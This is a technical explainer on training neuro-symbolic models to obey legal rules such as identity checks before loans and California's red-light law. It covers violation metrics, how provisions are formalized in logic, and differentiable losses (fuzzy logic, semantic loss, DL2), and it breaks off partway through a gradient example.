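# Training neuro-symbolic models to respect explicit legal constraints while learning from data

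## What it means for a trained model to follow a legal rule

A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with explicit rules written in logic. This combination is of interest wherever computers make decisions regulated by law, such as in lending or driving. Past decisions contain much of the information a model needs to predict well, but they also contain the mistakes and breaches of the people who made them. A network that learns only from those decisions will learn the breaches too. The rules give the model a source of information separate from past decisions.

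### Losses, labels and formulas

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. A lender's network might take in an applicant's income, debts and documents and return a number between 0 and 1, the probability of approval. To train it, engineers collect past cases together with the decision in each, called the label. They also choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label. The usual loss for yes-or-no decisions is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the label. If the label is "approve" and the network returned 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it returned 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

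A logical rule combines simple statements, each either true or false, through connectives such as "and", "not" and "implies". For example, the rule that a lender may not approve a loan unless it has verified the applicant's identity can be written as "approve implies verified", or approve → verified. This formula is false only when the lender approves the loan without having verified the applicant's identity. If the lender refuses the loan, the formula is true whether or not it verified the applicant's identity. "Not verified implies not approve" is equivalent, because it is false in exactly the same case.

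The network connects to the rule through what the field calls concepts, which are facts that the network infers from raw input and that the rule uses. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an alarm that must sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates from video whether there is a burglary, another estimates from a seismic sensor whether there is an earthquake, and the rule connects both to the alarm. In the loan case, "verified" could be a concept if a network has to determine it from a scanned passport, or it could be a field in the bank's database.

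### A thousand past applicants

Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past applicants and had verified the identity of 950. Of the other 50, it approved 40 and refused 10. Accuracy is the share of the model's decisions that match the lender's past decisions. A model that obeys the rule must refuse all 50 unverified applicants, so it disagrees with the lender on 40 of them and its accuracy can be at most 96%. A model that matches every past decision has 100% accuracy but breaks the rule 40 times.

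Ordinary training can produce a model that breaks the rule more often than the human staff did. If nothing else in the files separates the 40 unverified applicants who were approved from the 10 who were refused, the loss is lowest when the network returns 0.8 for all 50, because 80% of them got a loan. A lender that approves whenever the output exceeds 0.5 would then approve them all, committing ten more breaches than the staff, and accuracy could still be 99%. A score of 96% does not show that a model obeys the rule either, since a model can reach it by approving the same 40 unverified applicants and misjudging 40 verified ones.

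One way to avoid the ceiling is to score the model only on cases whose true label obeys the rule. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) do this in *DeepSaDe*, a method for training networks under guaranteed constraints, because the comparison would otherwise be biased against the constrained model. Applied to the lender's cases, this leaves 960, on which a model that follows the rule can reach 100%.

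The formula "approve implies verified" simplifies real identity law. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation requires banks to verify a customer's identity before establishing a business relationship, and to refuse the relationship if they cannot. But it lets them postpone verification when lower risk justifies the delay, and open an account early if safeguards block transactions until the checks are complete. In the United States, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), calls for risk-based procedures that verify identity within a reasonable time after the account opens.

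### Legal rules and background knowledge

Much neuro-symbolic research concerns rules that, unlike legal rules, cannot be broken. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, give the example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. This rule is background knowledge about how the world is, so every correct label satisfies it. When some labels in ROAD-R, a collection of annotated street videos, had a vehicle both approaching and moving away, Giunchiglia and colleagues treated them as known errors in the data.

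Neural networks also make predictions that contradict background knowledge. For example, a person's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than their risk within five. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained standard models on patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the risk at each horizon from one to ten years. For over 99% of patients, the neural networks predicted a lower risk at some longer horizon than at a shorter one. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did so for around 20%. When a rule is always true, as it is here, correcting a model's predictions to satisfy it need not reduce accuracy.

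*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) formalizes the assumption by calling a dataset consistent with a formula if every input-output pair in it satisfies the formula. The paper's software generates artificial learning tasks and enforces consistency, either by discarding samples that break the formula or by replacing the output with the nearest one that satisfies it. When the outputs were true-or-false values, a network trained on such data without the formula had the best accuracy in the paper's comparison and almost no violations. A network can therefore learn a rule from labels alone when the labels obey it, but from the lender's labels it would learn to break the rule.

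A legal rule states what ought to happen, and the data may contain violations of it. Database designers have long had to deal with this. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and contrast two kinds of entry. If no employee can hold a temporary and a permanent contract with the same employer at once, a record of someone who does is wrong, and the database should reject it. A library book is due back within three weeks, but some readers keep it longer, and the library needs a database that can record this. *SBVR 1.4 RTF*, from the industry standards body Object Management Group (OMG), makes the same distinction for business rules. It separates definitional rules, about what is always or never the case, from behavioral rules, about what people must or must not do, and OMG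 treats the fact that people can violate behavioral rules as fundamental.

Like the overdue books, the lender's 40 approvals are accurate records of decisions that should not have happened. The lender could delete those rows or change their labels to "refuse", which would probably help a lot with a rule this simple. But the cleaned file would no longer record what the lender did, and a network trained on the 50 corrected examples is not guaranteed to refuse the next unverified applicant.

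The same conflict arises in work on business processes. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, describe compliance rules as binding "even if historical data suggests otherwise". Their banking example, which forbids transfers to a new beneficiary before identity verification is complete, is close to the loan rule. In one of their experiments, which enriched the test set with compliant cases, only 4% of the training cases from a hospital's sepsis records and 18.25% of those from a log of loan applications complied with the rules. Many of those rules are patterns extracted from the logs rather than law, so the figures don't measure how often hospitals or banks break the law, but they show how few lawful examples a model may have to learn from.

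*When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) shows how much the labels matter when comparing methods. It studies language models that extract relations between people and places from documents. The rules are background knowledge, for example that if A is the spouse of B, then B is the spouse of A. The original labels omitted many true relations and so broke the rules. Against those labels, a method that used feedback from the rules to correct the model's output ranked fifth of eight. When Sun scored the same predictions against revised labels with most of the gaps filled, that method ranked first. The lender's labels contain no clerical errors to correct, so measuring accuracy against its history will still count 40 lawful refusals as mistakes.

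### One decision, two cases, or a whole group

The loan rule applies to one decision at a time, so an inspector can tell from a single file whether the lender broke it. Other legal rules concern pairs of cases. For example, two applicants who differ only in religion should get the same answer. If they don't, the breach lies in the difference between the two decisions, even though neither is unlawful by itself. Still other rules concern groups, such as a requirement that approval rates for men and women stay within some margin of each other. *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, a 2026 tutorial by Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, names the last two kinds as constraints that neuro-symbolic training can include, in the form of similar treatment for similar individuals and equality of opportunity across groups.

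How a rule can be checked depends on whether it applies to individuals, pairs or groups. A loan rule that applies to each applicant separately needs 1,000 tests for 1,000 applicants, but a rule that compares applicants has 499,500 possible pairs, most of them too dissimilar to be relevant. The whole set of decisions either meets or breaks a group rule, and the result can change when the mix of applicants changes, even if the model treats each applicant as before. Relabelling is also harder when a pair of decisions breaks a rule, because the rule alone does not determine which decision to change.

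A rule that relates a model's answers on two inputs can be checked without labels. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested whether language models judge the relation between two sentences consistently. If the first sentence contradicts the second, the second must contradict the first, so they only had to swap the sentences and compare the model's two answers.

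### Counting breaches

The lender's 40 breaches are 4% of all 1,000 cases, but 80% of the 50 cases in which the rule forbade anything. A reader who sees only the first figure will think the lender almost always follows the rule.

Li and colleagues define global violation as the share of all cases in which the model breaks a rule, and conditional violation as the share among cases in which the "if" part of the rule holds. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, had a global violation of 18.6% and a conditional violation of 60.3% on the symmetry rule after training on a standard collection of sentence pairs. The global figure is lower because most pairs involve no contradiction in either direction and so satisfy the rule trivially. A model can also lower its global figure just by making the "if" part true less often.

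Both ways of counting are in current use. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) measures constraint satisfaction as a proportion of the whole test set. Sun counts only the instances that trigger a rule, and leaves the score undefined for a document that triggers none. Sun's baseline model, GPT-5.2, triggered no rule in about 85% of documents, and where it did trigger one, it failed to complete the required relation 90% of the time. Counting the documents that triggered no rule as compliant would have given a very inconsistent model a high score.

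The conditional figure depends on how the rule is worded, because equivalent wordings can have different "if" parts. In "not verified implies not approve", the "if" part covers the 50 unverified applicants, and the figure is 80%. In "approve implies verified", it covers everyone the lender approved. If the lender approved 600 people, the same 40 breaches come to 6.7%, and approving another 200 verified applicants would lower the figure to 5% without reducing the number of breaches. It is better to define the denominator by the facts of the case than by the model's decisions. The violation rate is then the number of cases in which the model's decision broke a rule, divided by the number of cases in which the rule applied. The loan rule applies whenever the applicant is unverified.

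The count of all cases still shows how much a rule matters in a given population, which the conditional rate cannot. A conditional rate calculated from 50 cases is also coarse, since each decision changes it by two percentage points.

### Soft and hard constraints

A soft constraint is a rule whose violation carries a penalty in training but remains possible afterwards. The common recipe, as Oneto and colleagues write it, is to minimize

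task loss + λ × (sum of the rule penalties),

where the task loss measures disagreement with the labels and λ, a number that the engineer picks, sets the weight of the rules. For the lender, the penalty would grow with the probability of approval that the network gives to unverified applicants. On the 40 awkward cases the two terms pull in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on λ. Goyal and colleagues point out that such penalties can reduce violations in the training data without eliminating them, and that even a model with none left in training may break the rule on a new case.

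A hard constraint is a rule that the final output cannot violate, given the model's readings of the concepts. The lender could use the network only to predict creditworthiness, and approve a loan only when that prediction is favorable *and* the applicant is verified. Then no setting of the weights can produce an approval without verification. Derkinderen and colleagues get the same effect in the alarm example by computing the alarm directly from the burglary and earthquake readings. The soft version instead trains a separate network to predict the alarm and penalizes it when its output is inconsistent with those readings. A hard constraint does not protect against errors in the readings themselves. If a network classifies a forged passport as real, the lender can approve a loan to someone it has not identified without violating the formula.

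The terms "soft" and "hard" can be confusing because Meyer and colleagues call a rule soft when people can break it. In that sense every legal rule is soft, including one that an engineer has built into a model as a hard constraint.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a lender might train a model on branch customers, 5% of whom are unverified, and then use it on a website where 30% are. If the model was trained with a soft constraint, a low violation rate in the branches does not guarantee a low rate online.

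## Translating a legal provision into a formula

"Approve implies verified" is short because it leaves out the exceptions in real identity law. A fuller translation requires many more choices, and California's red-light rule shows most of them. Subdivision (a) of Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21453* requires a driver facing only a steady circular red signal to stop at the limit line, or before the crosswalk if there is no line, or before the intersection if there is neither. The driver "shall remain stopped until an indication to proceed is shown". As an exception, subdivision (b) allows a driver who has stopped to turn right, or to turn left from one one-way street onto another, unless a sign prohibits the turn. A driver who turns must yield to pedestrians in the adjacent crosswalk and to any vehicle close enough to be an "immediate hazard".

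### Predicates, facts and the decision

An engineer starts by choosing predicates, which are statements that are true or false of particular things, such as "this signal is red". This takes some interpretation. "Red" has to mean a circular red with no other signal lit, because the provision covers a circular red "alone", and a red with a green arrow beside it is a different case. "Stopped" needs a tolerance, because a sensor rarely reads exactly zero. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, counts a car as standing still if its speed is within 0.1 meters per second of zero. Under that definition, a car that rolls over the line at walking pace has not stopped.

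The engineer then separates the facts from the decision that the rule regulates. The color of the light, the sign and the pedestrians are facts, which a network may have to read from camera images. The decision is whether to enter the intersection. "Has stopped" results from an earlier decision, but it is a fact by the time the driver considers turning.

### The obligation and its exceptions

The simplest version uses propositional logic, as the loan formula does. With ¬ for "not", it is

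red → ¬enter.

This formula forbids every right turn on red. To add subdivision (b), let "turn" be true if the car is making one of the two turns the provision allows, and write ∧ for "and":

red ∧ enter → turn ∧ stopped ∧ ¬sign.

A car may now enter on red only if it is making such a turn, has stopped first, and faces no sign against turning. The duty to yield is a separate sentence in the Vehicle Code, so it can have a formula of its own:

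red ∧ enter ∧ turn → ¬pedestrian ∧ ¬hazard.

A single long formula would forbid exactly the same entries into the intersection. Using two formulas lets anyone who counts breaches distinguish a driver who ran the light from one who made a permitted turn but cut off a pedestrian.

"Hazard" is a single statement about the whole scene here, but the provision concerns *any* vehicle that is too close. First-order logic can express this, because it has variables for individual things and the phrases "for every" and "there is":

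for every vehicle v: turns_on_red(driver) ∧ hazard(v, driver) → yields(driver, v).

The same formula works for any number of vehicles. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) gives a larger example in Prolog, a logic programming language. It translates a German rule that forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake if a solid white line separates the lanes. The Prolog version has variables for the driver, the vehicle ahead, both lanes and the line, and it prohibits only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane. First-order logic can also express a rule that compares two loan applicants, but a rule about approval rates for whole groups needs arithmetic as well.

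### Time

The formulas so far have no before or after, and "remain stopped until" needs both. Linear temporal logic describes a sequence of moments with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Leaving the exception aside, the duty becomes

always (stopped_at_red → (stopped until proceed)).

The standard "until" also requires that the signal to proceed eventually comes. If a recording ends while the light is still red, a driver who waited correctly would count as having broken the rule. Logicians have a weaker "until" without that requirement, which suits this provision better.

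Linear temporal logic can order events but cannot measure the time between them. *TR2MTL* (2024), which formalizes traffic rules with a language model, therefore uses metric temporal logic, whose operators can carry time intervals. An engineer could then require the car to stand still for two seconds before turning. The California provision sets no minimum duration, so the engineer would be adding that requirement.

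### Obligations, permissions and priorities

If "red → ¬enter" describes what drivers do, it is false whenever someone runs a red light. Deontic logic avoids this by expressing the duty as "it is obligatory that the driver stops", which remains true when the driver doesn't stop. It can also express a permission, such as one that lets a driver turn right on red but leaves the driver free to wait.

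Some legal rules do not require anyone to do anything. Zin and colleagues took 20 rules from German court decisions on the solid white line. Under one, crossing the line does not also violate the ban on overtaking, and under another, a pedestrian may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. The language model they tested failed to formalize either rule with any of three methods.

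Once it is clear which duties apply, the engineer can usually drop the deontic operators, because training requires only a description of lawful output. A permission is then represented by having no constraint.

Exceptions cause a different problem because, in classical logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion. If an engineer writes both "red → ¬enter" and "waved through → enter", no decision satisfies both formulas when a police officer waves a driver through a red light. Defeasible logic avoids this conflict by letting a stronger rule override a weaker one. The red-light provision would become three short rules, from lowest to highest priority: a driver must stay stopped, a driver who has stopped may turn, and a driver may not turn where a sign prohibits it. If the legislature adds another exception, the engineer adds and ranks a fourth rule instead of rewriting one long condition.

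*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of formalized traffic law, describes a framework that layers exceptions over base rules. For example, the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception permits it, with caution, to get around a stalled vehicle. The survey also describes rulebooks, which rank rules by importance so that a car that cannot obey all of them breaks the least important. In one proposal, not harming pedestrians ranks above traffic law, which ranks above conventions such as zipper merging.

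Rules can also conflict where the text gives no exception. Lin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a signalized intersection behind another vehicle at 7.7 meters per second. The car could not keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which German law forbids without good reason. None of the language model's three proposed actions was both safe and lawful, so the system switched to an emergency plan and stopped the car. Lin and colleagues had defined the emergency plan as a good reason to brake hard, which is sensible but is their own definition.

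### Vague terms

German law requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To turn "large enough" into a number, Lin and colleagues use

safe distance = v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + v × t,

where v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, b and c are the hardest braking each can manage, and t is the reaction time. The formula takes the car's own braking distance, subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead covers while it brakes, and adds what the car covers before its brakes engage.

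The result depends on the parameters. Lin and colleagues set the following car's braking rate b to 6 meters per second squared and its reaction time t to 0.4 seconds. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 meters per second squared and both travel at 72 km/h, the safe distance is about 21 meters. With a reaction time of one second, it is 33 meters. A German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in meters, gives 36 meters. Manas and colleagues report that an earlier formalization drew on this rule of thumb and on court interpretations, with help from legal experts. A car following at 25 meters would be lawful under only the first of these three distances.

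Engineers have also based thresholds on behavior. Manas and colleagues describe one project that analyzed hundreds of lane changes to find how much sideways movement typically interferes with other traffic, and another that allowed 5% above the speed limit to match how police enforce it. Both choices probably make a car fit in better with human drivers. But a threshold fitted to what drivers do or what police tolerate can make the formula permit ordinary breaches, when it was supposed to be independent of them.

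Some legal provisions specify a number. In Austria, according to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*, a motor vehicle overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 meters in built-up areas and 2 meters elsewhere. Even this rule has a vague exception, which allows a driver going no faster than 30 km/h to leave less space "in accordance with road safety".

The word "generally" in the German distance rule is harder to replace with a number. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) gives two versions of the rule, one to detect definite compliance and one to detect definite violations. The version for violations applies only where "generally" clearly holds, for example when neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 meters per second. Leaving the cases in between undecided seems more honest than setting a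 single threshold, but someone still has to decide them.

### Letting a model judge the vague element

An engineer can also leave a vague term in the formula as a predicate and have a model judge whether it holds. Rulemapping, a commercial method for drawing a provision as a tree of yes-or-no questions, does this. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested it on incitement to hatred under § 130(1) of the German Criminal Code. The author is affiliated with the company behind the method. In simplified form, with ∨ for "or", the tree is

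(incites hatred ∨ calls for violent or arbitrary measures) ∧ suited to disturb the public peace ∧ (targets a protected group ∨ a section of the population ∨ an individual for belonging to either).

A language model answers each question separately, using notes drawn from legal commentaries and court decisions. Ordinary code then combines the answers. A legal researcher with no background in this offense built the tree and its notes in about three hours, then spent another four to five hours refining them on about 50 practice cases.

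The main test used 868 German social media posts on which two lay annotators agreed. For comparison, von Cossel gave the same models the legal material and the steps in a single prompt and had them produce the final verdict. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that were punishable according to the annotators, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flagged.

| Model | Precision, tree | Recall, tree | Precision, single prompt | Recall, single prompt |
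|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

With the single prompt, the models flagged far too many posts. Most models flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a different subsection covers. The tree corrected much of this, but it made two of the models miss half or more of the punishable posts. One wrong "no" on a required element clears a post, so each additional element raises the chance of a miss. If a model recognizes each of three required elements 90% of the time, independently, it recognizes all three only 73% of the time.

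The labels are also less reliable than they look, because lay people produced them. GPT-4o with the tree kept a recall of 0.89 on 102 posts labeled by a legal expert, but its precision fell to 0.62. Only nine of those posts were punishable, so neither figure is reliable.

### Systems built on a constraint solver

The design in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (Lee, 2026) relies mostly on fixed numbers to calculate fines for traffic offenses such as drunk driving under South Korea's 2026 sentencing guidelines. A language model extracts facts from police records and cites the source of each, and a prosecutor must approve every fact. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, then calculates the sentence.

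The category depends on blood alcohol, with thresholds at 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20 percent. Z3 counts aggravating and mitigating factors, and in a tie, factors about the act outweigh factors about the offender. Three similar convictions within five years lead to a recommendation of imprisonment, which overrides any fine. For a driver at 0.12 percent with the factors in balance, the range is 5 to 8 million won. Lee's guarantee that the fine is free of hallucination covers only the calculation. The language model and the prosecutor must still judge whether a driver posed a "high risk to public traffic safety". Lee has not yet built the system, so its accuracy is untested.

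Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, used a language model to write the formulas. They used 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's financial regulator, which averaged 13 variables and 31 constraints each. In one case, an insurer's own capital was 111% of its risk capital, which put it in the band from 50% to 150%, and it had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The solver Z3 showed that the law, the facts and "no penalty" could not all hold together, which establishes a violation under the formulas. It then found the smallest change to the facts that would avoid the penalty, which was to carry out the plan.

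That advice is incomplete. For this capital band, the formula also requires the insurer to have removed certain people and obtained approval for assets. The listed facts include neither, and Z3 can assign any value to unlisted facts, so its solution could treat both requirements as met. Hsia and colleagues also report 100% accuracy for the solver at repairing cases, against 33% for the language model alone, but the solver's score was guaranteed because its own output defined the right answer.

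Rulemapping, the Korean design and the Taiwanese system all apply formalized law at inference, when the system handles a case. None of them trains a network on the formulas, but they are still useful evidence for such training because it requires the same translation first.

### Errors when language models write the formulas

Human reviewers accepted the language model's first attempt in 75 of the 87 Taiwanese cases (86%). In the others, it left out affected clients, failed to set fines to zero where it should have, or wrote constraints that contradicted each other. Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. Hsia and colleagues' system checks that the law's formulas are consistent and rewrites them if Z3 does not find a violation in the case. Since every case had ended in a penalty, a formula that penalized every firm would pass both checks.

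Zin and colleagues found more errors with GPT-4.1 on their 20 German rules. It formalized 15 correctly when prompted to work through four stages, including listing the parts of the rule and describing the traffic scene. It got 12 right from the ordinary text with 19 worked examples, and 11 from a simplified legal English. These scores differ by only a few rules. In one error, the model wrote "and" instead of "or", so a lane for traffic going straight or turning left had to be for both. It tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. It translated many "unless" clauses correctly but did not consistently rank conflicting rules.

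Errors can also occur in the "if" part of a rule, where each wrongly included situation would impose a duty that the law does not. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu et al., 2026) tested how well models could match 310 Chinese traffic provisions with the situations in which each applies, using a taxonomy of 227 categories. Without extra training, the small model Qwen3-8B found 96% of the correct categories (recall), but only 19% of the categories it chose were correct (precision). For example, it often matched provisions that mention traffic lights with intersections, even when they did not specify an intersection. Training a short prompt for each category raised precision to 76% and kept recall at 95%.

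GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these figures probably overstate the errors a current model would make. Even with better models, someone still needs to compare the formula with the law, because a solver can find a contradiction between two formulas but cannot detect that a consistent formula misstates the provision.

Training cannot correct such a mistake either, because it can only make a network satisfy the formula. If a team trains a driving network on the 21-meter threshold and counts violations with the same formula, the network can follow the car ahead at 25 meters on every trip and record no violations. A court that applied the half-speedometer rule could find a breach on every trip.

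## Turning a formula into a training signal

Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when an output changes slightly, but a true-or-false value provides no useful gradient. Suppose a network gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of approval and, from a scanned passport, a 0.6 probability that the identity is verified. With a cutoff of 0.5 for both, "approve implies verified" is true. It stays true if the approval probability moves to 0.79 or 0.81, so the slope is zero.

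Differentiable logic replaces "true" and "false" with a number that varies smoothly with the network's outputs. Several methods do this, and they give different numbers for the same applicant.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and turns the connectives into arithmetic. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, treat the network's outputs as degrees of truth and recommend these definitions:

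- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ab
- a or b = a + b − ab
- a implies b = 1 − a + ab

The last is the Reichenbach implication, which gives 1 − 0.8 + 0.48 = 0.68 for the applicant. Other implications give the same value when both inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but not for values in between. The table also shows the equivalent wording, "not verified implies not approve", whose inputs are 0.4 and 0.2.

| Implication | Definition of a → b | approve → verified | not verified → not approve |
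|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + b, but at most 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Goguen | b/a, or 1 if a ≤ b | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gödel | b, or 1 if a ≤ b | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With Goguen or Gödel, an engineer who merely rewords the rule changes what the network learns from it.

The rule covers every applicant, so a Logic Tensor Network (LTN) also has to combine many truth values into one. For "for every", Badreddine and colleagues use a generalized mean of the errors:

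truth = 1 − [((1 − t₁)^p + … + (1 − tₙ)^p) / n]^(1/p),

where t₁ to tₙ are the truth values for the n cases and p is a number the engineer picks. Take the lender's 1,000 applicants, and let the bank's records settle who is verified. If the network approves the 50 unverified applicants at 0.8, the rule has truth 0.2 for each of them and 1 for the other 950. With p = 1 the formula is a plain average and gives 0.96. With p = 2 it gives 0.82, with p = 10 it gives 0.41, and as p grows further it approaches the worst case, 0.2. Badreddine and colleagues present p as a way to allow for outliers. For a legal rule the outliers are the breaches, which argues for a higher p than one would choose for background knowledge with exceptions.

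LTNs can also restrict "for every" to cases that meet a condition, using what Badreddine and colleagues call a guarded quantifier. "For every unverified applicant, not approve" has a truth value of 0.2 whatever p is, because the 950 verified applicants are left out of the calculation and contribute no gradient. This is the training counterpart of counting breaches only where the rule applies.

In an LTN, the labels are also written as formulas. In one, "approve" holds for every applicant the lender approved, and in another, "not approve" holds for everyone it refused. Another aggregation, usually the same generalized mean, combines all the formulas' truth values into a single satisfaction score, and the loss is 1 minus that score. The label formula contradicts the legal formula on the lender's 40 unlawful approvals, so the score cannot reach 1.

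### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat the outputs as probabilities instead. Approval and verification can combine in four ways, and if the two are independent, their probabilities are:

- approve, verified: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- approve, not verified: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- refuse, verified: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- refuse, not verified: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

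The rule permits every combination but the second, so the probability of satisfying it is 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.68. Adding up the probabilities of the permitted combinations is called weighted model counting. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total, −ln 0.68 = 0.386.

Semantic loss matches Reichenbach on this small formula by coincidence, and the two can differ on longer formulas that repeat a statement. Semantic loss depends only on which combinations the rule permits, so equivalent wordings always have the same loss. Without the independence assumption, the two statements could be correlated, and outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 would be compatible with any probability of satisfaction from 0.6 to 0.8.

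When a rule determines whether a single statement is true, semantic loss reduces to the ordinary loss for a label. If the bank's database records an applicant as unverified, the loan rule allows only "refuse", and the semantic loss is −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61, the same as the ordinary loss for the label "refuse".

A rule also produces a loss on cases that have no label because nobody has decided them yet. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits using 100 labeled images and the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a penalty on uncertain predictions, with no logic in it, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from making the network's predictions more confident. When all the labels were available, the rule made almost no difference.

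### Formulas that are expensive to evaluate

Two statements have four combinations, but the 41 labels in the ROAD-R street videos have about 2.2 trillion. Software can often avoid listing them by compiling the formula into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. Compiling is very slow for some formulas, so researchers have used partial circuits, which cover only some of the permitted combinations and therefore give a lower bound on the true probability.

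In AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen explain that a partial circuit's gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the circuit for the loan rule so far contains only "approve, verified", with probability 0.48. Raising the probability of approval raises the circuit's probability, so training would push toward approving an applicant of doubtful identity. But in the full formula, raising the probability of approval lowers the probability of satisfying the rule.

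Their method, LUBAC, adds a second circuit built from the forbidden combinations found during the same search. One minus the total probability of these combinations is an upper bound. Using both circuits limits how far the estimated gradient can be from the true one and adds almost no running time. In their tests, training with a single bound sometimes generalized better, but its results varied much more. Dierckx and colleagues tested LUBAC on learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, a kind of probability model, and have not yet tried it in a complete neuro-symbolic system. The estimated gradient can still be somewhat inaccurate, and large formulas can still take a long time to compile.

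Fuzzy logic avoids the counting but can use a lot of memory. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) estimated that the standard implementation would need over 100 GiB for 200 rules on street video. Most rules mention only a few labels, and by leaving the other labels out of each rule's computation, they trained with all 243 ROAD-R rules on a 24 GiB graphics card. With 20% of the labeled data, the Gödel version raised detection precision from 26.8 to 30.8. With all the labeled data, the Gödel version lowered precision from 33.4 to 32.2, while the Łukasiewicz version raised it to 34.4. The product connectives that Badreddine and colleagues recommend changed precision by at most half a point.

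### Violation as a distance

Many legal rules compare numbers, and for these it is natural to measure how far a model is from complying. DL2, a system introduced by Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, assigns the comparison t ≤ u the loss

max(t − u, 0).

The loss for "and" is the sum of the losses of its parts, and the loss for "or" is their product. The formula's loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. If a rule requires a following distance of at least 33 meters, a car following at 25 meters has a loss of 8, and a car at 33 meters or more has a loss of zero.

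The loan rule must first become a comparison, and different comparisons give different losses. "Approve ≤ verified" gives a loss of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. "Approve ≤ 0.5 or verified ≥ 0.5" gives 0.3 × 0 = 0, because 0.6 is above the 0.5 threshold. The loss can also depend on units. The car's loss of 8 becomes 800 if the engineer measures in centimeters. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, use a fuzzy comparison that removes this dependence by dividing the excess by the sum of the two sizes. The car then gets a truth value of 1 − 8/58 = 0.86 in either unit.

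Fischer and colleagues designed DL2 partly to avoid flat regions, where the gradient is zero although the formula is false. For example, the Łukasiewicz "and" is max(0, a + b − 1). If a and b are both 0.2, its value stays at 0 after any small change, so training cannot start. The DL2 loss for requiring both to equal 1 is 0.8 + 0.8, and it falls if either a or b rises even slightly.

DL2 can also train on inputs that are not in the data. At each step, a search algorithm alters a training input within set limits to find a version on which the network breaks the rule. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that violation. This helps when the training set contains few violations.

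### Where the gradient goes

Write a for the probability of approval and v for the probability that the applicant is verified. The semantic loss of the loan rule is

L = −ln(1 − a(1 − v)).

Its slopes at a = 0.8 and v = 0.6 are

∂L/∂a = (1 − v) / (1 − a(1 − v)) = 0.4 / 0.68 = 0.588

∂L/∂v = −a / (1 − a(1 − v)) = −0.8 / 0.68 = −1.176.

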